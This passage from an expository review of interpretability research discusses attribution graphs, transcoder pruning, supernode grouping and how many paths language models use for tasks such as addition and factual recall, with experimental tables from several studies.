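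A cumulative threshold at least fixes how much influence survives and lets the size of the graph vary. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead use a fixed cutoff, deleting any node whose contribution is below a set size. They study errors on realistic tasks, with prompts that average more than 12,000 tokens on one benchmark. If a model reaches its answer through thousands of small contributions, a fixed cutoff can delete most of them, whatever their total. Tan and colleagues also explain the difference in score between the wrong token and a better one, so anything that supports both equally cancels out before pruning begins. This makes the cause of an error easier to see but leaves out whatever the two answers have in common.

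Besides pruning, researchers can get a small graph by training a transcoder to use fewer features. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-2 by training transcoders of the same design with different numbers of active features and pruning the resulting graphs by different amounts. For a given final size, a moderately pruned graph from a transcoder of intermediate density did better than an unpruned graph from a very sparse one or a heavily pruned graph from a very dense one. They recommend training with roughly 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have.

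If researchers follow this advice, pruning discards 80% to 90% of the active features that the transcoder found. The method captured these parts of the computation before leaving them out, whereas error nodes stand for parts it failed to capture. A finished diagram doesn't show the pruned features or the computation that the error nodes stand for.

When Lindsey and colleagues score a pruned graph, they add each deleted node's output to the error node at the same layer and position. They do this before taking absolute values, so two deleted features that push in opposite directions partly cancel. The score could therefore understate how much activity pruning removed.

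### Steps that the transcoder merges

Some steps are missing from the graph even before pruning, because a cross-layer transcoder can collapse a chain of similar features into one.

Ameisen and colleagues connect this to how the numbers in the residual stream grow from layer to layer in many language models. New information then outweighs older information unless the model keeps amplifying the older information that later layers use. A per-layer transcoder represents each round of amplification as a separate feature, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent all the rounds with one feature.

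Shorter chains also have fewer places to break. If the transcoder misses one feature in a long chain of amplification, the reader can't trace the signal back any further, which Ameisen and colleagues call "chain-breaking". But shortening the chains gives the graph a different causal structure from the model. If the Copenhagen and Denmark features in the earlier example also reinforce each other in the original model, Ameisen and colleagues consider the transcoder mechanistically unfaithful for leaving this out of the cross-layer graph.

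The reader can recover pruned features by raising the threshold, but not merged steps, because the transcoder never represented them separately. To see those steps, the reader would need to build another graph with per-layer transcoders. The replacement score doesn't help detect merging, since it tends to be higher when paths are short, and a transcoder that merges real steps can score higher than one that represents them separately.

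### Supernodes and the published diagram

After pruning, researchers choose the features that seem important and group them into supernodes. There is no fixed rule for this. Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens, or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism.

A supernode can contain very different features. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode contains features that respond to "Michael", a feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and features that respond to both Michael Jordan and unrelated things. One feature of this last kind is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. The researchers include such features if part of what they respond to matters for the prompt. That is reasonable for a single prompt,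 but it means that a label such as "Michael Jordan" describes the researchers' interpretation of the group more than what each feature does.

Grouping also removes the edges between features in the same supernode. Ameisen and colleagues generally want these features to promote each other, but the simplified diagram draws each supernode as a box and shows only the edges between boxes. The averages behind those edges give more weight to features that get more of their input from outside their box. If several Texas features strengthen one another over many layers, the diagram shows only one box labelled "Texas" and an arrow into it.

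The researchers don't measure whether their supernodes are coherent and leave readers to judge this. They also write that grouping by hand probably loses information. In arithmetic, they could check a feature's label against every possible two-digit sum, and this showed that they had mislabelled one. From example texts alone, they had mistaken a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 for a feature about sums that end in 5. They suspect that in less tidy areas they are putting features with distinct roles into broad categories such as "harmful request".

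The published diagram leaves out still more. Ameisen and colleagues say they deliberately did not measure the diagrams' sufficiency (how much of the model's behaviour the parts shown would reproduce), because the diagrams often omit parts that are necessary but "boring". For the addition prompts, for example, they leave out features that represent that the prompt is a maths problem. Without these features the model might not add the numbers at all, but they don't help to explain how it adds 36 and 59.

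This choice is defensible for a diagram meant to show the interesting part of a computation, but readers need to know about it. Ameisen and colleagues call their case studies "simplified stories of even the limited understanding" that their graphs capture. They hope future work will find more principled ways to pick out the interesting parts and measure what is lost. One idea is to compare a family of similar prompts and set aside the features active on all of them.

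At least one widely seen diagram does have scores. It is a hand-annotated subgraph for Gemma-2-2B, featured on Neuronpedia, that covers the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas and groups 21 features into five supernodes. Birardi and Paulo report a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30 for it. The replacement score means that the other 70% of the influence involves error nodes or features that the annotators left out.

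### What automated grouping changes

Fully annotating a graph by hand takes one to two hours, so several groups have tried to automate the work. Birardi and Paulo use probe prompting, in which a language model writes four or five short prompts that resemble the original but involve different concepts, and software records how strongly each feature responds to each word in them. One feature was most active on "is" in the original Dallas prompt, which seems uninformative. In the new prompts it was most active on various small words, but always just before "capital", so the method labelled it as a feature for saying "capital".

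Fixed rules then assign each feature one of four roles: detecting a particular word, representing a broader concept, responding to a relationship, or promoting an upcoming word. Features with the same role and name become one supernode, and the method leaves out any feature that behaves inconsistently across the prompts.

For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo started with 1,182 features, and their method grouped 458 of them into eight supernodes. The resulting diagram had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the hand-made version. It accounted for much more of the influence with only three more boxes, probably mainly because software can include hundreds of weak features that a person would skip. Even so, 724 features were left ungrouped, and nearly half of the influence lay outside the diagram.

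Better coverage hardly changed the results when Birardi and Paulo used the groups to alter the model's answers. For each of 49 states, they suppressed the features for that state and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The model switched to "Austin" for 40 states with the automatic groups and for 38 when the Dallas groups came from the human annotation. It never switched with random features. The small diagram does contain features that affect the answer, but its success in this test is little evidence of how much of the computation it covers.

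The rules still depend on judgement. Birardi and Paulo adjusted the cutoffs on a few trial graphs and haven't tested how sensitive the groups are to them. Their method groups features by what they respond to, so two features can end up in the same group even if they feed different parts of the graph. *ADAG* (2026) instead describes each feature by which inputs drive it and which outputs it promotes. An algorithm then clusters features with similar profiles, which is closer to grouping them by the paths they lie on.

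Patel and colleagues give a language model a description of each feature and ask it to form the groups. They then test whether another model can tell from a group's description which features and texts belong to it. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the automatic groups scored at least about as well as the human ones. The human annotators had grouped 34 features per graph on average, and the full automatic method grouped 208. But the number of groups rose only from 6.6 to 8.3, so most of the extra features went into groups that already existed. The test scores measure how well the labels fit the groups, so a diagram could score well while leaving out much of the computation.

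Patel and colleagues also tested 100 prompts like the Dallas one, after pruning to a threshold of 0.4, which left about 40 to 80 features. The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two others, the pruned graph contained features for that step but the method missed them, and in the last it contained none. The high success rate after such heavy pruning is good evidence that the intermediate step is usually among the strongest parts of the graph. In the prompt with no such features, the model may have skipped the step or spread it over features too weak to survive pruning.

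Automated grouping still favours a tidy account because researchers write that preference into the instructions. Patel and colleagues tell the model to produce a "cohesive" graph that highlights the main meaning of the prompt, to leave out features for grammar and sentence structure, and to form groups that each seem connected to at least one other. In a final pass, the model drops groups with no clear connection to the prompt's "reasoning chain" or the predicted output, though the instructions protect groups for competing answers. This pass reduced the average graph from 11.1 groups to 8.3 and left out about 43 more features. The model doesn't see the edges between features or each feature's layer and position, so it can't check whether a group it drops carries a large share of the influence.

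## How many paths do the circuits studied so far use?

Published case studies rarely count paths. They usually describe routes between groups of features or between larger parts of a model, and each route contains many paths. Even at this coarse level, the best-known circuits have more than one route. They differ in how many routes they have and in whether the extra routes do the same job or a different one.

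### Dallas, Texas and Austin

After the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. In the diagram that Lindsey and colleagues drew from the attribution graph, features for "Dallas", helped somewhat by features for "state", activate features related to Texas. Features for "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. Both groups promote "Austin", directly and through a third group of features for saying "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connect directly to that third group.

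The simplified diagram has seven routes: three from "Dallas", two from "capital" and two from "state". The familiar chain from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" is one of them. It leaves out "capital", which the model needs to name a capital rather than some other fact about Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the diagram by inhibiting five of the groups, one at a time. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model switched to other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Inhibiting the "capital" features produced the opposite pattern. This is good evidence that the two branches are separate, but it doesn't distinguish the two-step route from the shortcut, because both start at the Dallas features.

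A second experiment tests the Texas step more directly. The researchers inhibited the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps produced "Atlanta", "Victoria", "Beijing" and, for the Byzantine Empire, "Constantinople", though some places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention. So changing the intermediate place can change the answer, but the swaps don't measure how much of the original 98% depended on that place and how much on the shortcut.

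Descriptions of how much a path matters vary, even within one paper. Lindsey and colleagues write that the model performs "genuine two-step reasoning" which "coexists alongside" shortcut reasoning, and later that the replacement model's decision "hinges on" the chain of intermediate steps. The first description leaves open which route matters more, while the second implies that the model would not reach the answer without the chain.

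The joint report from five organisations uses a more modest verb for Gemma-2-2B, which it calls a relatively weak model. On the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Lindsey and colleagues write that the model "used" the intermediate hop, in addition to "shortcut" paths straight from Dallas to Austin. This is evidence that both models have both kinds of route. Neither account reports how much the shortcut contributes, so neither shows that the two-step route is the main one.

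### Michael Jordan's sport

The 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues found two primary routes to this answer. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and goes through features for saying a sport, which promote basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at a group of features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and goes through features related to basketball, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football". The Michael Jordan group and a group for phrases such as "sport of" also have direct edges to the answer.

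Of the two main routes, the first narrows the answer to a sport and the second picks out which sport. A one-path account that runs from Michael Jordan to basketball explains why the model chose basketball over other sports, but not why it named a sport rather than a team or a city.

Ablating either the sport group or the Michael Jordan group had a large effect on the score for "basketball", and a "comparatively smaller effect" on the other group. Ameisen and colleagues take this to confirm the parallel structure. It is evidence that the routes are largely separate, but it doesn't show that they are independent, because ablating one group still affected the other.

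### Adding 36 and 59

In the addition example, Claude 3.5 Haiku is given "calc: 36+59=" and computes the last digit on one path and the approximate size of the sum on two others, one less precise than the other. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding such a pair, which activates features for sums ending in 5. On one of the approximate paths, features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and then to a feature for sums near 92. The only number ending in 5 within five of 92 is 95, so the two results together determine the answer.

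Ameisen and colleagues call the pairing features "lookup table" features, and they show why the model needs something like them. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions, so it has a part that depends on the first number, g(a), and a part that depends on the second, h(b). Whatever g and h are,

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

Suppose that a feature detects sums of 5 directly from the two numbers, each of which adds its own contribution to the feature's input. The input must exceed the feature's threshold for both 1+4 and 2+3. The inputs for 1+3 and 2+4 have the same total as those two, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold, and the feature will wrongly be active for that sum. A general sum feature therefore can't read the two numbers in one step. Each route needs an intermediate stage, however many routes there are.

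To test the graph, the researchers set each group of features to the negative of its usual activation. Negating the last-digit features of either number suppressed the whole last-digit route but left the approximate-size features mostly intact. Negating the approximate-size features suppressed the approximate-size route and left the last digit unchanged. Of the three prompts, this one gives the clearest evidence of parallel routes.

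The effects on the answer are harder to interpret. With the "ends in 6" features suppressed, the model answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and ends in 8, as if the model had added 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. The experiment supports the division of labour between the routes, but not a digit-by-digit theory of what the model does when one input is missing.

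Suppressing later features spread the model's answers over a range instead of replacing them with another single answer. The range was about five with the pairing feature reversed. It was wider with the feature for sums ending in 95 reversed, perhaps because the features for sums near 92 were still active.

The same features take part in longer circuits. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's founding. Lindsey and colleagues recognised five features from the simple sums in this graph, where they combine with two groups of features about when journals began. Suppressing the pairing feature had a weak direct effect on the output, but its indirect effect, through the sum and output features, was strong enough to change the prediction. An account that followed only the direct edge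 would have missed most of the feature's effect.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This explanation describes a single chain of steps, and nothing like it appears in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the "95" that the model gave in that conversation, and found the same input, lookup-table and sum features as before.

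### Arithmetic as a collection of rules

The idea that models add by combining rough rules predates attribution graphs. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in four openly available models, using prompts such as "226 - 68 =". They first looked for a circuit of attention heads and MLPs, and tested it by replacing all activations outside it with averages. In Llama3-8B, the circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance, averaged over the four basic operations. They measured performance as the score of the correct answer relative to the highest score.

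They then kept only the most important neurons in the middle and late layers. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%), or 3,200 over 16 layers, were enough for the correct answers. They could match 91% of these neurons to a rule that people can state. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when an operand is even or falls within a certain range. Each rule that applies to "226 - 68" raises the score of 158 a little, and together these increases produce the model's answer.

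The ablation results are consistent with this. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule cut accuracy on the prompts it applied to by 29 points on average, from 95%. Most answers stayed correct, partly because other rules still supported them. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers removed neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy to near zero.

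Prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching rule neurons on average than prompts it got right, but those neurons together pushed slightly less strongly towards the correct answer. A count of paths, like a count of neurons, is a poor measure of how strongly they support the output.

Later work divides the same ability differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B for the units, tens and hundreds digits, with rules inside each group, such as "the result has 6 in the units position". Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses three routes, but two of them estimate the size of the whole sum. In Llama, addition and subtraction share the units neurons most, with 36% of the 50 top-ranked neurons in layer 17 in common, compared with 18% for hundreds and 2% for tens.

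*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) presents evidence that models add in a more unified way, by representing numbers on a shape like a helix and applying trigonometric operations. Lindsey and colleagues write in the joint report that attribution graphs of the same task don't recover that shape. They suspect that transcoders "shatter" it into many lookup-table features, because training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not geometry. If so, some of the many paths in a graph of addition would be pieces of one operation.

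### The 28 addition neurons

The most compact account of addition in a general-purpose model comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies Llama-3.1-8B on plain sums and on questions about hours, months and weekdays. It identifies 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in layer 18, that take part in all four tasks, although some of the 28 matter only for certain tasks. One prompt asks what time it will be a given number of hours from now. Changing only the MLP in layer 18 had these effects on the model's accuracy:

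| Change to the layer 18 MLP | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.28% |
| Keep the 28 neurons and set all others to zero | 78.82% |
| Set the 28 neurons to zero | 48.44% |
| Reverse the sign of the 28 neurons | 16.67% |

The 28 neurons clearly matter, and they can replace the rest of that layer with little loss. But the model still answers almost half of the questions correctly without them, so it has other ways to reach the answer. The experiment in the second row leaves every other layer intact, so it shows only that the 28 neurons are enough within one MLP, not that they are enough for addition.

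Summaries can make a circuit sound like the only place where a model does a task. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a paper on what it means to credit AI models with understanding, describes Llama-3.1-8B as performing different kinds of addition "in the same place", a circuit of just 28 neurons. The model does reuse this circuit across tasks, but it keeps some of its accuracy when those neurons are turned off, so the circuit isn't the only place where it adds.

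### Facts as sums of weak evidence

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, argued that language models also recall facts by addition. They studied the open model Pythia-2.8b on short prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Since every component adds its output to the residual stream, they could estimate how much each attention head raised or lowered the score of any word. They could also split a head's contribution by the tokens it drew from.

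One study found four mechanisms that contribute to factual recall. Some heads read the subject and extract facts about it, whatever the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, one such head promotes "basketball". Other heads read the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a list of countries, without favouring the correct one. Mixed heads do both. The MLPs at the final position mostly boost the same broad set of answers as the relation heads. Only the correct answer gets support from both the subject and the relation, so it has the highest total when the contributions are added.

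Chughtai and colleagues illustrate how a model can add up evidence from several circuits with the example of detecting multiples of 6. The model could memorise them, or it could give a number one point for being a multiple of 2 and another for being a multiple of 3, then answer yes if the total is above 1.5. Neither test is enough alone, because each also gives a point to many numbers that aren't multiples of 6. They speculate that models tend to use such sums because several shallow circuits need fewer sequential steps than one deep circuit.

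This evidence is limited because Chughtai and colleagues wrote a small dataset by hand and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. Their main measure covers only a component's direct effect on the output, so it captures less about paths through later layers. However, the division between subject and relation matches the two routes that Ameisen and colleagues found for Michael Jordan using a different model and method. Together, the studies make the two-source structure more credible than either does alone.

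Later research on factual recall has looked more at the order of the steps. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), for example, improves recall in several languages by intervening both at an intermediate recall stage and at the final translation into the output language. This supports the view that recall happens in a sequence of stages, and many heads could still add their contributions together within each stage.

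*Summing Up the Facts* also warns that the 26-head circuit researchers found by hand in GPT-2 small, for sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, covers only the choice between the two names. The researchers scored one name against the other, as Tan and colleagues did with right and wrong tokens, so the circuit leaves out how the model knows that a name comes next and is smaller partly for that reason.

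### Years and rhymes

In another example of spread from the joint report, the interpretability company Goodfire traced how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some features were active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, and they promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Others promoted large numbers whatever the year, which is better than chance but often wrong. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't seem to help.

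This account differs from an earlier one of the same behaviour mainly because many of the new features respond to very few inputs. According to Lindsey and colleagues, this narrowness probably results from training transcoders to be sparse. Such training can favour one narrow feature that handles a whole case over several general ones. Comparing graphs for many starting years might show a simpler common mechanism.

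To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models appear to combine dedicated features for "-ent" with features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", which fit the rhyme imperfectly. Lindsey and colleagues call this a possible "consensus of heuristics", but they say it may also be an artefact of feature splitting.

Nikankin and colleagues counted neurons, and Chughtai and colleagues counted attention heads. Both are parts of the original model, so a transcoder can't have created them. These results are therefore stronger evidence than the rhyme graph that some behaviours draw on many contributors.

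### Circuits that are small by design

Researchers have also tried training models whose circuits are compact from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each part connects to few others. The researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of several simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on ordinary text. When the researchers removed only the circuits' nodes, a tiny fraction of the model, performance on the tasks collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Many claims about compact circuits don't establish both.

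*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models one at a time, far more than in dense models, including a small ordinary one, Pythia-70m. Weight-sparse models show that a network can handle simple language tasks with short, readable circuits. They are weaker evidence about ordinary models, which are not trained to be sparse, and the 16-fold gap suggests that ordinary models spread the same tasks much more widely.

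Even in the sparse models, a circuit's size depends on how accurate it has to be. The 2025 paper reports that including more edges could make circuits as accurate as desired. A claim about the size of a behaviour's circuit is therefore incomplete without the circuit's accuracy.

### Why the counts differ

Addition gives the best comparison, because so many groups have studied it:

| Study | Model | Unit | Size of the account |
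|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | groups of features | three routes |
| *Modular Arithmetic* | Llama 3 8B | groups of neurons, by digit | three circuits |
| *Arithmetic in the Wild* | Llama-3.1-8B | neurons in one layer | 28 neurons |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B | neurons in 16 layers | 3,200 neurons per operation |

The counts in the last two rows differ by a factor of more than 100, although the models are closely related. Much of the gap comes from the studies' different goals. One looked for neurons in a single layer that several kinds of addition share, and the other looked for enough neurons across half the model to produce correct answers. The 3,200 neurons are also a small fraction of each layer, so the same result can be described as either "compact" or "spread over thousands of parts".

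Changing the model seems to affect the number of paths less than changing the unit does, at least where researchers kept the method fixed. Nikankin and colleagues report similar results in all four models they studied, and Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure for addition in the 18-layer model as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Chughtai and colleagues saw similar mechanisms in several other models, though relation heads in the larger ones seemed to depend more on the subject. None of these comparisons covers a recent frontier model, so they provide little evidence on whether spread grows with scale.

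What each path computes depends on the task. Recalling a fact uses the subject and the relation, while adding two numbers uses the size of the answer and its last digit. A question like the Dallas one adds an intermediate step that a shortcut can skip. But the details vary even between prompts that mean the same thing. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

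The case studies are also not a random sample of what models do. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. On the other prompts, the model may have spread the computation over more paths than anyone could follow, or the transcoder may have missed the features that mattered.

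## Does a small graph that reproduces the answer describe the mechanism?

Researchers often test a circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the model still gives the same answer. The arithmetic circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found passed such a test. Passing shows that the circuit's parts are sufficient for the answer. A one-path account usually also implies that the full model needs those parts and uses them the same way they work in isolation, but the test doesn't show either.

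### Two copies of the input

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a very small example in which a perfect score is consistent with several mechanisms. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond.

In the example, an input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Y therefore always equals X, and the path through either node is enough to produce it.

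Suppose a researcher looks for a circuit by setting every node outside it to 0 and comparing its output with the real system's. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all match. Only the empty circuit fails, because its output is always 0. So A and B are each sufficient, but neither is necessary, because the output changes only if both are off.

Choosing the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, the only candidate that describes the whole system, and leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. No general preference for simple explanations can break the tie, because swapping the names of A and B leaves the system unchanged. A search algorithm that returns {A} does so arbitrarily, perhaps because it checked A first.

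Interventions on single nodes identify the mechanism. The table shows what each circuit predicts will happen when one node is set to a fixed value. If a circuit leaves out a node, it predicts that changing that node has no effect.

| Intervention | Real output | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
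| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

Each one-node circuit gets two of the five rows wrong. If {A} were the full circuit, the output would be 0 whenever A is off, and turning on B would do nothing. Only {A, B} is right in every row.

Setting A to 1 when X is 0 gives A the value it would have on a different input. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. As long as at least one candidate fits every test exactly, adding tests can rule out perfect fits but never add new ones. With only the original test, we can report that either route is enough, but naming just one would go beyond the evidence.

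This works neatly because the researcher knows that A and B exist and which values to try. In a large model, a backup route may operate on only some prompts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would expose it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as an open problem.

### When several circuits fit

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence could, in principle, single out one value for it. Whether a circuit is identifiable depends on the model, the tests, the set of candidate explanations and the error measure. Collecting more data with the same tests makes the scores more precise but can't separate two circuits that both score perfectly.

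Some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond invented examples. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) exhaustively studied toy networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. Many circuits remained even after they required both an accurate output and a minimal size. They also found explanations for networks with random weights. Nobody can search a commercial language model exhaustively, so the number of rival circuits there is unknown. A circuit search that returns one graph does not show how many others would have scored as well.

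A trained network may run one particular algorithm, but researchers still need evidence that distinguishes it from the others that fit. Someone who believes in a single true mechanism has even more reason to want tests that can identify it.

Comparing a result with what the same method finds in a random network is a cheaper check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes repeating the analysis on B copies of the network with randomised weights and computing

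p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 randomised copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The researchers applied this test to classifiers that predict whether a film review is positive from the internal activity of BERT, an older language model from Google. At every layer, the classifiers did much better than guessing but not significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT.

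The same comparison would be useful for circuits. If a search finds an equally small and accurate graph in a scrambled network, the score is evidence about the search more than about the model. But the comparison wouldn't settle the choice between A and B, because both routes exist.

### Two ways to prune a decomposed model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, mainly by researchers at Goodfire, compares small and large graphs of the same behaviour in a small language model. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and the researchers trained it on ordinary text.

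They split each of its 24 main weight matrices into a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input (v) and writes one direction to its output (u). A leftover term makes up any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 were ever used, and a typical token needed 205 of them. Switching off subcomponents alters the original network's weights, whereas using a transcoder replaces its MLPs.

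An auxiliary network gives each subcomponent a causal importance, g, between 0 and 1 for each token. The researchers then multiply the subcomponent by a mask, m, which can take any value from g to 1. A subcomponent has to stay fully on if g is 1, but can be on, off or anywhere in between if g is 0. The model's output should stay the same whichever masks the researchers choose within these ranges.

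Switching off unimportant subcomponents separately is a much more demanding test than switching them all off together. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that only removes everything at once could treat both as unimportant. Removing either one alone shifts the score by 5, so both count as important under the stricter test.

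The researchers can't try every combination, so they choose some masks at random and use an optimisation procedure, called the adversary, to search for masks that damage the output as much as possible.

To explain a single prediction on a single prompt, they prune further and keep only the subcomponents that matter for that prediction. Instead of ranking nodes by influence, an optimiser repeatedly tests the output and keeps as few subcomponents as it can. The researchers ran it in two ways:

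- The *small graph* needs to produce the answer only when every subcomponent outside it is off.
- The *robust graph* also needs to produce the answer when subcomponents outside it are partly or fully on, including under masks that the adversary picks.

### Closing a bracket

Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with probability 0.547. The small graph for this prediction has 14 subcomponents and the robust graph has 158. The model has four layers, numbered 0 to 3, so layer 1 is the second.

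The small graph is easy to interpret. In it, information about "<" passes through layer 2's attention to the position of "v", where it activates MLP subcomponents in layers 2 and 3 that promote ">". These 14 subcomponents predict the bracket correctly when everything else is off, but fail completely when the adversary chooses the other masks.

The path that the researchers trace through the small graph doesn't include layer 1's attention. To see whether that layer matters, they removed its output subcomponents at the position of "v":

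| Where the researchers removed them | Probability of ">" before | Probability of ">" after |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.547 | 0.015 |
| Robust graph, adversary choosing the other masks | not reported | 0.021 |
| Robust graph, everything else off | about 1.000 | about 1.000 |

Removing the layer makes the original model lose the prediction almost entirely. The last two rows use the same 158-subcomponent graph but lead to opposite conclusions about the layer. It looks dispensable when everything outside the graph is off, but when the rest of the network can interfere, removing it has nearly the same effect as in the original model.

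Layer 2's attention matters too. Removing its outputs from the original model lowered the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raised the probability of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicted some kind of bracket but no longer identified the right one. What layer 2 attends to also depends partly on what layer 1's attention has already moved. The two layers therefore work partly in sequence, so a path that goes straight to layer 2 omits part of the mechanism.

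However, the small graph does include subcomponents that matter. Its two largest direct contributors to ">" are also the two largest in the robust graph. Removing either one from the original model cut the probability to 0.158 or 0.243, and removing both cut it to 0.046.

A component can also be necessary without revealing much about the mechanism. Removing most of layer 3's attention outputs lowered the prediction only slightly, to 0.498, but removing one more subcomponent in that layer nearly destroyed it. The researchers think this subcomponent sets the typical size of the activity that later parts of the model receive, which explains little about how the model closes brackets.

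### "Her" and "his"

In "The princess lost her crown", the model predicts "her" after "lost" with probability 0.586. The small graph for this prediction has six subcomponents in two paths. One path carries the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost". The other detects the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns.

The researchers scored each graph with the remaining subcomponents off, at random strengths, and at strengths chosen by the adversary. The robust graph for the corresponding sentence about a prince, where the model predicts "his", shows the same pattern:

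| | Original model | Rest off | Random strengths | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her", small graph (6) | 0.586 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "her", robust graph (150) | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "his", robust graph (160) | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The six subcomponents give "her" a higher probability than the whole model's 0.586, so the small graph doesn't reproduce the model's uncertainty. The optimiser rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the whole model, and the graph leaves out whatever supports other words. The researchers explain that the six subcomponents can produce "her" but don't suppress the paths that would predict something else. Those paths don't affect the result while the test keeps them off.

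The small graph also worked on a similar sentence about a lady, giving "her" a probability of 0.895 with everything else off, but only 0.275 with everything else at random strengths. The six subcomponents therefore matter for more than one sentence, but they don't produce the answer reliably unless most of the model is off.

The prince's small graph also has six subcomponents. Its diagram suggests that the model predicts "his" because it recognises a prince as male. But when the researchers ran the sentence about the princess using only those six subcomponents, the model still predicted "his".

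The four subcomponents on the path from "prince" are active in female contexts as well as male ones, though less often. The researchers suggest that the model defaults to "his" unless something indicates a female subject. A test on the original model supports this. Removing the subcomponent that brings the female information into the final layer's attention output changed the top prediction for the princess from "her" to "his".

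The small graph therefore gives the right answer for the prince for a reason its diagram doesn't show. Part of the difference between the two sentences is that the female path is inactive for the prince, so there is no reason to include it in a graph for him. Checking the graph only on the prince's sentence would not have revealed the problem.

### How much the score depends on the test

"Switching off" a component can mean setting it to zero, to its average, or to the value it has on another input. Researchers have to choose, and the choice can change the score of the same circuit. The two-copy example shows this. Suppose that X is 1 half of the time, and someone tests the circuit {A}:

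- If they replace B with 0, the circuit is always right.
- If they replace B with its value on a randomly chosen input, the circuit is wrong a quarter of the time. This happens when X is 0 and the borrowed value is 1.
- If they replace B with 1, the circuit is wrong half of the time.

Working with weights avoids choosing a replacement value for each activation, but researchers still need to choose the masks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports how well the full decomposition predicts ordinary text under several choices of mask. For each error, the last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same error.

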